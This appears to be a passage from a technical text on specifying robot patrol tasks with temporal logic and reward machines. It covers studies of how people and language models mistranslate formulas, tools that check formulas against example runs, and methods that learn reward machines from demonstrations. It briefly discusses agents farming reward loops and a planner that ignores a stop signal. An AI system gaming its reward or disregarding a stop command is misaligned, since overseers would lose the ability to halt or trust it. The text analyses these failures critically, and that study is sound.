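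A designer can also simulate a bare reward function and look for loops that yield net reward, but the function contains no separate statement of the goal to check the results against. Comparing two reward functions number by number can mislead, since they may differ only by potential-based shaping.

How well the checks work depends on the type of error.

| Error | Check that can find it | When the check misses it |
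|---|---|---|
| Unreliable detectors | Compute what a parked robot achieves, with sensor errors in the model | The model assumes perfect sensors |
| Empty satisfaction | Look for redundant rules, and compute whether the policy ever meets an alarm | The model omits the robot's ability to unplug alarms |
| Broken assumptions | Test for well-separation, and search the controller for traps | The model omits the robot's ability to hold a door shut |
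| Omissions | None, if no proposition describes the missing fact | Always |

Checks can detect the first three errors only if the model includes a way to exploit them. This matters more for a learner than for a synthesised controller. A synthesis program computes its strategy from the model, so if the model treats the door as independent of the robot, leaning on the door gives no advantage. A learner trained in the real building can discover by trial and error that leaning works, even though the specification passed every check.

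The best hope of catching an omission is that a person notices the problem in a simulation or after deployment. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the general rule behind their judgement, and that some requirements seem obvious only after a program has violated them. They propose using evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, the model and the tests, and then running the checks again. For example, a night guard might report that the patrol robot leaves doors open. The designer would then add a proposition for open doors, find a detector for it, and check whether the robot can satisfy the new rule by never opening a door.

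## How well do people and language models write and check these specifications?

A program can find a label sequence that satisfies one formula but not another, but somebody still has to write the formulas and decide whether that sequence should be accepted. Even researchers who know LTL get more than a quarter of simple formulas wrong when they translate from English, although LTL adds only a few operators to "and", "or" and "not".

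### Writing formulas from English

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-round study of how well people write and check LTL specifications. First, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions for each other, which showed where people disagree. Greenman and colleagues turned the most revealing questions into a survey and gave it to 57 students from the next year's course, then to 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and finally to 11 students who reasoned aloud. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

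| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students reasoning aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G, which happened in 64 of 398 answers. One prompt asked for a rule that each time the red light is on, the blue light must be on at that step or a later one. The correct formula is G(Red → F Blue). Without the G, the rule applies only if the red light is on at the first step.

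When reading formulas, people more often made the opposite mistake and added a G. For example, Red → XXX Red concerns only the first and fourth steps, but some participants took it as a rule for every step. Someone who reads F A this way will think it requires the robot to keep returning to A. The survey can't show how common this misreading of F A is, because none of its formulas or prompts has the form GF.

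Many participants also misread "until". About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that x U y can hold even if y never becomes true. Under this misreading, the patrol robot could leave A and park in the corridor without breaking the rule A → (¬C ∧ ¬D) U B.

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 more answers. Two classes of students who had studied temporal logic got 21 and 25 percent of their formulas wrong, and 24 researchers, most of them at a symposium on the subject, got 34 percent wrong. A class of embedded-systems students got 66 percent wrong before their lecture on LTL and 63 percent wrong after it, although the later questions were harder. Judging whether a given sequence satisfies a formula was much easier, with error rates of 2 to 8 percent for the people who knew temporal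 logic and 20 to 27 percent for the embedded-systems class.

Several errors from the two studies matter for repetition. Here they are, carried over to the patrol.

| Error | Formula the designer writes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out G | F A ∧ F B ∧ F C ∧ F D | One visit to each room |
| Leaving out the G of a rule | A → (¬C ∧ ¬D) U B | Nothing, if the robot starts in the corridor |
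| Taking G to mean "repeat this" | G(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D))) | Staying in A forever and also reaching B |
| Expecting F to pick the first occasion | GF(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D))) | Endless visits to all rooms, in any order |
| Writing GF for "ends up in A and stays" | GF A | Endless visits to A, with any number of exits |
| Writing U for "visits A at least twice" | F A U F A | One visit to A |

People rarely took G to mean "repeat this". Two people wrote G(Blue ∧ X ¬Blue) for a light that alternates between on and off, but G applies at every step, so the light would have to be both on and off at the second step.

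The error with F is more worrying because experts make it too. For "Red is on exactly once", 14 people in the 2024 study wrote F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red). They seem to have assumed that F refers to the first red step, but the formula also holds if red was on any number of times before. Readers could make the same assumption about the nested patrol template that Menghi and colleagues list, because it appears to require visits in a fixed order but doesn't.

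The 2024 study also covers LTL on finite sequences, a version that many software tools use. It has the same symbols, but "always" and "eventually" apply only up to the last step. This changes the meaning of GF A, which now holds exactly when the robot is in A at the last step, because no later step remains in which it could reach A. FG A then means the same thing. If a designer pastes the unordered patrol formula into such a tool, the formula requires the robot to finish in all four rooms at once.

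The same group has turned its list of errors into teaching software, the LTL Tutor, described in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026). The tutor makes multiple-choice questions by rewriting a correct formula to match a known misconception. In one question, a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination. The correct answer requires the motor to be off on arrival, and a wrong answer, `on U dest`, leaves that out. A learner who picks it probably has a specific misunderstanding of "until", so the tutor explains that point and chooses later questions accordingly.

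### Checking somebody else's formula

Designers who don't write formulas themselves may still have to approve them. Two experiments examined this task using *signal temporal logic*, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as position. Each of its operators has a time interval. For example, F[0,30](x > 5) requires x to exceed 5 at some point in the next 30 steps.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) recruited 62 people for *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, paired with specifications for the blue team's movements. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it took the flag home without a blue robot running into an opponent. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan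 could satisfy it, or that some plan would satisfy it and lose.

Participants got 45 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it were just as confident when wrong as when right. Replacing the symbols with indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole explanation.

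If people stop at one good plan, making them work through more examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a similar game. Participants in two groups had to draw three paths that satisfied a specification and won the game before calling it valid, or one path that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether its paths satisfied the specification. A control group only read the specification and judged whether it was valid.

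Accuracy was 65 percent overall, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The groups that drew paths scored 66 percent without feedback and 67 percent with it, and the control group scored 62 percent. These differences were not significant. The drawing groups took about twice as long as the control group. Guessing would give 50 percent because there were only two possible answers, which may partly explain why these scores look better than those of Siu and colleagues.

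The participants' paths suggest why drawing didn't help. In the group without feedback, when a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than correct ones to come with paths that satisfied it. These participants understood the rules well enough to draw winning paths, but then concluded that the rules guaranteed a win. A patrol designer can make the same mistake by sketching three clockwise laps. All three satisfy the unordered formula, but they don't show that it also permits a hundred entries into A before each visit to B. One participant used a better method and imagined a robot that was trying to lose.

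The percentages from these two experiments don't transfer directly to patrol formulas. Every operator had a time limit, so a finite path was enough to determine whether a formula held, and participants never had to imagine an endless run. Neither experiment included GF, a Büchi automaton or a reward machine. The tendency towards approval probably transfers, because it doesn't depend on the time limits. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the LTL data from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that the students had more trouble with sequences that violated a formula than with those that satisfied it.

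### Language models as translators

Language models now translate many English instructions into LTL correctly. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* compares several models on three benchmarks and counts a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula. The paper's own translator is a small classifier that picks from fixed options instead of generating text, so that it can run on a robot's onboard computer.

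| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small classifier | Best small language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and moves objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| 1,992 sentences for nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% | 52.2% |
| 599 commands for a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 83.6% |

The two large models had no special training for the task, while the classifier and the small language models did. The small models do worst on the nested sentences, whose test formulas have structures absent from their training data. For a robot with a limited set of standard missions, a small translator may be good enough.

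The mine benchmark does test recurrence. One of its 11 families of commands is "patrol", which covers up to three places or a named group, with one GF term for each place. A command can combine "patrol" with up to two other requirements. But these scores are averages over all families, so a model could do well overall and still translate "patrol" badly.

A formula that matches the reference may also be wrong, because the reference itself may be wrong. For repeated visits to several places in sequence, the paper's pattern library nests F inside GF, as in the "sequenced patrolling" template. A model asked to specify a patrol of A, B, C and D in that order could reproduce this template exactly, and the formula would still allow the robot to visit them repeatedly in reverse order.

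Some of the errors language models make resemble people's. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave models a few worked examples before asking them to translate ordinary written requirements. The models did well on most of the requirements, but on one they often reversed the "if … then". The same error would turn the conditional patrol formula, "if D's door keeps opening, the robot patrols", into "if the robot patrols, D's door keeps opening". Every robot satisfies this, because no robot can keep entering D unless D's door keeps opening, so the reversed formula requires nothing.

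Models can also write a formula with the correct structure but link it to the wrong facts. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that translation systems had reached near-perfect scores on older benchmarks, but that those scores didn't measure *grounding*, the step that links words to the propositions available in a particular setting. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, tested grounding with harder requirements. GPT-4o got 14.7 percent right after five examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 15.4 percent and their own system got 27.8 percent. The models' main error was using propositions that didn't match the ones provided, or making up new ones. The two general models are far behind today's, so these scores are weak evidence of current accuracy.

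A program can easily catch a made-up proposition by comparing the names in the formula with the list of detectors. If the model instead picks the wrong detector from the list, the error is harder to notice. For example, if a building has detectors for "at the door of A" and "inside A", a patrol formula using either one looks sensible, but only "inside A" requires the robot to enter.

### From text to a reward machine

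Software can also convert a translator's LTL output into a reward machine. For example, if the translator turns "keep patrolling A, B, C and D" into the unordered formula, software can convert that formula to the four-state counter and then to the patrol machine. These conversions are mechanical, so they preserve any error in the formula. If the translator leaves out the four Gs, the method of Camacho and colleagues produces a machine that gives a reward only once, when the robot has visited every room, and the robot can then stop moving without losing any reward.

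A language model could instead write the machine's states and rewards directly, but a faithful translation of a reasonable request can still reward farming. For example, "Give a quarter of a point for each room in order, and start again after a mistake" describes the machine that rewards the robot for walking back and forth between A and D. Because the translation is faithful, comparing the machine with the request would not reveal the problem. It could be found by listing the machine's cycles, or by running the machine on that walk and adding up the rewards.

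### Judging examples instead of formulas

If people struggle to write formulas and tend to approve bad ones, asking them to read a model's output and click "accept" is a weak safeguard. Another model could do the checking instead. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) generates several candidate formulas for finite sequences and finds sequences on which they differ. Panels of language models then judge whether each sequence fits the English description, and the system uses their verdicts to revise the formulas. But if all the candidates are equivalent, no sequence separates them, and the system accepts them without any judgement, even if they share a mistake. The judges may also misread the description in the same way as the model that translated it, and no model has access to preferences that the designer didn't write down.

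Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present PICK, a tool that also starts from several candidate formulas and looks for sequences on which they differ. The user still makes the judgement, but has the easier task of accepting or rejecting each sequence and need not look at a formula at all. PICK normally drops a candidate after two of the user's answers contradict it.

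This can work for endless behaviour. Although no finite part of a run can show whether GF A holds, any two LTL formulas that are not equivalent differ on some sequence made up of a finite beginning and a cycle repeated forever. PICK shows such a sequence as a short diagram with an arrow back to the start of the cycle. For the patrol, the user might see the following runs.

| Endless run | F A ∧ F B ∧ F C ∧ F D | Unordered formula | Ordered formula |
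|---|---|---|---|
| One clockwise lap, then parking in the corridor | holds | fails | fails |
| Anticlockwise laps | holds | holds | fails |
| A a hundred times, then B C D, repeated | holds | holds | holds |

A building manager who has never heard of LTL can say whether a guard may stop after one lap. Rejecting the first two runs rules out the leftmost formula and is consistent with the ordered one.

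To test the method on LTL, Prasad and colleagues took three prompts from the earlier surveys and used as candidates the correct and incorrect formulas that trained participants had written. They asked 50 crowdworkers, whom they did not expect to know LTL, to judge sequences. The crowdworkers ended up with the right formula 56.0 percent of the time, while the trained participants had written a correct one 43.3 percent of the time in the 2023 survey and 44.0 percent in the 2024 survey. Most of the advantage came from the prompt "Red is on in exactly one state", and the differences on the other two were not significant. Crowdworkers who reached the right answer typically judged between 8 and 16 sequences per prompt.

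This comparison favours the crowdworkers, because the correct formula was always among their candidates, while the trained participants had to write one from scratch. The same researchers' experiment with regular expressions for text patterns is a fairer test, because everybody had the same four candidates. On one problem, 22 percent of the people who chose from the list were right, compared with 60 to 72 percent of those who judged examples. On another, all four candidates were wrong. Only 26 percent of the people who read the list noticed, while 66 to 70 percent of those who judged examples eliminated every candidate. The gains on the other two problems were smaller. Seeing the candidates alongside the examples made no significant difference.

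Examples helped here but not in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, probably because PICK chose them instead of the user. People who draw their own paths tend to draw what they already have in mind, whereas PICK selects cases where plausible formulas disagree. Users also have an easier task, since they judge one run at a time instead of every run that a formula permits. Even so, 56 percent is far too low for a guard robot, and none of the three prompts required a GF formula.

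The method also depends on having the right candidates. All three formulas in the table accept the run with a hundred entries into A, so that run doesn't help to choose between them and there is no reason for PICK to show it. The designer would discover the problem only by adding that example or by including a candidate that forbids repeated entries. One way to get such candidates is to apply known misconceptions to a model's answer, as the LTL Tutor does to create wrong answers.

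Users of such a tool also judge only the labels a run produces. If the beacons are at the doorways, a robot that never looks inside a room still produces the sequence A, B, C, D, and the manager will rightly approve that sequence. Showing the letters beside a replay of the run in a simulator of the building could help the manager notice that the robot stays in the corridor.

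## Can the specification be learned from examples instead?

A building manager who can't write or check a patrol formula may still employ a night guard who patrols well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would make the guard's behaviour optimal. If that reward depends on what happened earlier, the learner has to find the structure of a reward machine as well as the rewards on its transitions.

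*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) showed that an agent can learn a reward machine from experience, so the user need not specify one. But the learner in such work often sees the rewards, so somebody has already decided what to reward. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) instead use a learner that sees an expert's actions and the labels, but neither the rewards nor the state of the expert's machine. Their running example is a patrol of rooms A, B, C and D.

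### Reading memory from behaviour

In the building where all four rooms open off one central tile, a guard on that tile goes to B if the last room was A, and to C if the last room was B. The tile is the same both times, so the difference must come from the guard's memory, and the two histories must lead to different machine states. Comparing the guard's choices after A, B, C and D gives four states.

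Shehab and colleagues describe the expert by a *prefix tree policy* π(a | s, σ), the probability of action a in environment state s after the label history σ. If two histories σ and σ′ give different action probabilities in the same state s, they form a *negative example*, and the machine must be in different states after them. The reverse doesn't follow, because an expert may act alike in two different machine states. The algorithm has four steps:

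1. Collect the negative examples among all histories up to some length l.
2. Look for a one-state machine that separates every pair. A SAT solver does this, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints. Each value here stands for a possible transition, such as "label B leads from state 2 to state 3".
3. If no such machine exists, allow one more state and try again.
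4. Find rewards for the transitions that make the expert's policy optimal.

On our ring corridor, this method would fail to learn the patrol machine from a recording of good laps. A guard who always walks clockwise takes the same action on each tile on every lap, so there are no negative examples and the solver stops at a one-state machine. The recording fits a Markov reward for walking clockwise just as well as it fits the patrol machine. To recover the patrol machine's memory, the learner would need examples of the guard off its usual route, such as walking anticlockwise from C because it still has to visit B.

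The expert in the paper leaves its route because it maximises reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. Choosing uniformly at random among four actions earns a bonus of ln 4, about 1.39 per step, while the patrol machine gives a reward of at most 0.25 per step, so an optimal expert keeps at least 82 percent of the maximum entropy on average. It wanders but favours moves towards the next room, and the learner infers the machine from that bias. This works well if the learner has the exact action probabilities, but it is quite different from learning by watching a competent guard.

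### What the learner can recover

Even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't completely determine the machine. Two machines are *policy-equivalent* in an environment if their optimal policies give the same action probabilities for every state and label history. Renaming a machine's states or applying potential-based shaping produces a policy-equivalent machine. The learned version of the patrol machine might therefore reward the robot for waiting, as the shaped version did. If no alarm ever sounds in the building, the examples also don't determine how the machine responds to one.

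Up to this equivalence, the algorithm is correct if it receives histories of length |S| · u², where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. The proof tracks the environment, the true machine and the learned machine together. They have at most |S| · u² combined states, so any longer history contains a loop, and removing it doesn't change the final combined state. If the two machines conflict after a long history, they therefore also conflict after a short one.

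| Task | Evidence | Machines found, ignoring names |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol of four rooms on a 16-cell grid | exact policy, histories of up to 6 labels | the true one |
| Patrol with a hallway between the rooms | exact policy, up to 9 labels | the true one |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in turn | exact policy, up to 9 labels | the true one |
| Stack two arrangements in turn, avoid a third | exact policy, up to 8 labels | one that is smaller than the true one |
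| Robot arm touching three targets in order | a million recorded runs | two |
| Thirsty mice in a maze | 200 recordings of 22 steps | one |

For the first patrol, the theorem specifies histories of 256 labels, but six labels were enough. The hallway required longer histories because the shortest path to the last machine state grew from three labels to five. In the first patrol, assuming that a repeated label never changes the machine's state cut the negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264.

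In the block task with a forbidden arrangement, success and failure can look alike. The robot gets a reward of 1 forever after the right sequence and 0 forever after the forbidden arrangement. In both cases its actions no longer affect the reward, so it acts at random, and the learner can't tell the two machine states apart. With a limit of three states, the learner merged them. With a limit of four, the size of the true machine, more than 1,000 machines fitted the same evidence.

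Learning from recordings is harder because the learner has only action frequencies, and some differences between them are due to chance. Shehab and colleagues keep the differences that are statistically clear and look for a machine that fits as many of them as possible. For the robot arm, between 1 and 2 percent of the differences they kept were still wrong, and no machine fit them all. The search for the best fit found two different machines, and a million runs were not enough to choose between them.

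The mouse data come with no true reward machine to compare the learned one against. When the learned machine is limited to two states, it describes a mouse that first goes to the water, then explores or goes home. This agrees with what biologists had reported, although a two-state machine can describe few other kinds of behavior.

### Learning the labels as well

All of this assumes that the designer has supplied the propositions and their detectors. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes that assumption too. The solver chooses the label for each environment state and the machine's transitions together, using only sequences of grid cells and the expert's action probabilities after each sequence.

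On the 16-cell patrol, histories of nine cells were enough to recover the machine and the grouping of cells into rooms. All 36 solutions were renamings of the true one. But these histories produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 gigabytes, so the researchers had to give the solver only a sample of them.

Their active version selects which histories to compare. It starts with histories of six cells, which leave 1,152 candidates. It then looks for pairs of longer histories that lead to the same machine state in about half of a sample of candidates and to different states in the rest, and checks how the expert acts after each history. If the expert acts differently, this rules out the candidates that put both histories in the same state, which are about half of the total. With samples of 200 candidates, 96.6 percent of 30 trials reached the true solution by a history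 length of 13. Choosing pairs at random left 378 candidates on average. The active version needed 0.15 gigabytes for its negative examples and took half the time.

Shehab and colleagues call their method a foundational step and not a complete practical solution, since it needs a small discrete environment and the exact policy. It also requires someone to choose the cells that represent the environment, instead of choosing the propositions directly. The learner groups cells that play the same part in the expert's behaviour, so it can only find distinctions that the list of cells contains. If a guard looks into each room from the doorway, but the recorded state is just the guard's tile, no grouping of tiles can show whether the guard looked.

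### Fifty laps

Suppose the manager has a recording that ends after the guard has done 50 laps of the ring, 1,000 steps in all. The recording fits at least three specifications.

| Specification | States in its smallest machine | A run that would separate it from "forever" |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol forever | 4 | – |
| Patrol at least 50 times | 201 | 50 laps, then parking |
| Patrol until told to stop | 5, and a proposition for the signal | the signal sounds and the guard parks |

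Choosing between specifications requires information beyond the recording, however long the recording is. A recording of 5,000 laps fits both "at least 5,000 times" and "infinitely often" (a GF formula), and no finite run can prove or refute a GF formula.

The method of Shehab and colleagues excludes some machines by limiting the number of states. They point out that an expert might change its behaviour after histories longer than any the learner has seen. A limit of four states excludes a machine that counts 50 laps, which needs four waiting states for each lap and one for afterwards, or 201 in total. If the designer raises the limit to 201, the history length in the theorem rises from 320 steps to about 808,000. Preferring small machines is reasonable, but it is an assumption about guards that the recording doesn't support. With this preference, the learner would also never choose "until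 told to stop" from a recording without a signal, because that machine needs one extra state and so would never be the smallest.

Simplicity alone is a poor way to choose a formula, because the shortest formula that a good run satisfies is "true", which requires nothing. A learner that sees only good runs therefore has to prefer specific formulas, and one way is to compare how likely the run would be under each. If the guard had to do only one lap and then tossed a coin before each further lap, the chance of 49 more would be about 2 in 10¹⁵, so the recording of 50 laps practically rules out "at least once". But "at least 50 times" and "forever" both predict all 50 laps with certainty, so the recording doesn't favour either.

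The conclusion then depends on the *prior*, the probability that the designer gives each specification before seeing the recording. Suppose "forever" gets one half and the other half goes to tasks that end after N laps, where the chance that N is at least n is 1/n. After 50 laps, the probability of "forever" has risen to 50/51, or 98 percent. If the only alternative is instead a night shift of 100 laps, "forever" stays at one half after 50 laps. The reason the recording ends also matters. If the guard parks of his own accord after lap 50, that shows the task allows it, but a recording that ends because the memory card is full gives no such evidence.

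### Asking instead of watching

An example with 5,000 laps is consistent with "at least 50 times", but the manager can rule out that reading by rejecting a single run of 50 laps followed by endless parking. PICK, a tool from Prasad and colleagues, can display such endless runs, but someone has to supply the candidate formulas.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) generate the candidates automatically. Their learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis, picks another as a rival, and searches for a run on which the two differ. The teacher accepts or rejects this run, and either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent and the learner drops the rival without asking the teacher.

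In their example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before the next pickup. At one point, the learner's hypothesis requires only that a delivery eventually follow each pickup. The learner shows the teacher a run with two pickups and then a delivery, and the teacher rejects it, which rules out the hypothesis. The whole session took 16 questions with a hint from the teacher and 20 without.

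Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, 16 of them in simulated environments such as an office grid. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 trials. It needed an average of 16.2 labelled runs when any sequence was possible and 12.5 in the environments, including the initial random sample of ten. When the learner compared only three rivals at a time and stopped too early in an environment, testing its formula on random runs missed most of the wrong results. Sixty random runs exposed 3 of the 135 wrong results, and 300 exposed 21.

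Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 percent, but when the learner used an incorrect hint to restrict its search, its success rate fell to between 54 and 74 percent. Using the same kind of hint only to order the rival candidates did not cause a comparable drop.

For a patrol, the method has three serious limits:

- *Its runs are finite.* GF A and FG A then coincide, except on a run with no steps at all. In one experiment the target was GF A and the learner returned FG A. Its hint for "repetition" also stands for GF formulas, so it can't express the repetition a patrol needs.
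- *The list of formulas grows too fast.* The unordered patrol formula has 15 symbols. Listing formulas of up to nine symbols already produced 31.4 million candidates and used 3.4 gigabytes. Each further symbol multiplies the number by six or more, so 15 symbols would mean over a trillion. The experiments also assumed that the learner knew the target's size to within one symbol.
- *The teacher was a program that never made a mistake.* The learner deletes every formula that contradicts an answer, so a single wrong answer removes the right formula for good. Roy and Huang leave human teachers and wrong answers to future work.

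Other learners also use *equivalence queries*, in which the learner presents a formula, asks whether it is exactly right, and, if it isn't, requests a run that shows the error. Roy and Huang describe an earlier learner of this type by Alberto Camacho and Sheila McIlraith, and argue that non-experts can't be expected to answer such questions. The experiments on checking formulas support this argument, since people tended to approve faulty specifications even after drawing examples.

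In a *preference query*, the manager sees two runs and picks the better one. This adds little when learning a formula, because a run either satisfies it or doesn't. But when learning a reward machine, comparing a quick patrol with a slow one that visits the same rooms in the same order can reveal how much the manager values speed.

### Acting on several formulas at once

The learner doesn't have to pick a winner. Ankit Shah, Shen Li and Julie Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, give the planner a list of formulas with a probability for each. The planner can track all of them side by side, so the problem is again an ordinary decision problem with a larger product. They propose four aims:

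- Satisfy the most likely formula.
- Satisfy as many of the formulas as possible.
- Satisfy formulas with the largest total probability, which they call minimum regret.
- Satisfy enough of the likely formulas to keep the chance of missing the true one below a chosen limit.

Suppose that after the recording, the manager assigns a probability of 0.6 to "forever", 0.25 to "at least 50 times" and 0.15 to "until told to stop". As long as no signal sounds, a robot that keeps patrolling satisfies all three, so it doesn't need to know which one is correct. A robot that had settled on "at least 50 times" might have parked after 50 patrols.

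When a stop signal sounds on lap 80, the formulas conflict. Carrying on satisfies "forever" and "at least 50 times", which have a total probability of 0.85. Stopping satisfies "at least 50 times" and "until told to stop", which total 0.40. The second aim gives a tie, and under the other three (with a 20 percent limit for the last) the robot ignores the signal. This is a bad result because ignoring a stop signal is usually worse than stopping for no reason, and none of the four aims accounts for the size of the harm. The 0.6 probability of "forever" also came from the prior, because the recording contained no signals. It would be wiser for the robot to stop and ask, and better still to ask the manager before the first patrol.

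In their demonstration, a robot set a dinner table, a task that ends. For an endless patrol, the planner also needs one of the reward translations that can handle "infinitely often".

### What the designer still has to choose

Learning from examples removes the need to write a formula, and most people find it easier to judge a run than a specification. But somebody still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from. The boat that circles the lagoon in CoastRunners is close to optimal for the game's points, so inverse reinforcement learning applied to it would recover a reward for circling. The algorithm finds a reward machine that explains the expert's behaviour, whether that is a patrol or a loop that farms points. The designer distinguishes the two by choosing to learn from a guard instead of the boat. If a human guard skips room C on cold nights, the learned machine would reproduce that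 habit too.

The limit on the number of machine states is hard to choose. In the patrol experiments, the researchers knew that four was right. A manager who doesn't know the right number could take the smallest machine that fits the examples, but in the block task the smallest machine merged success with failure, and on the ring it would have a single state.

Of the designer's choices, the propositions are the least likely to be corrected by examples. Suppose the guard closes every door, but neither the propositions nor the recorded environment states include any information about doors. A manager who compared a lap with closed doors to one with open doors would immediately prefer the first. If the two laps have the same labels, no formula could explain that preference, so the designer would learn that a proposition was missing. But a learner that selects runs on which its formulas disagree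 will never show the manager that pair, because every formula treats the two laps the same.
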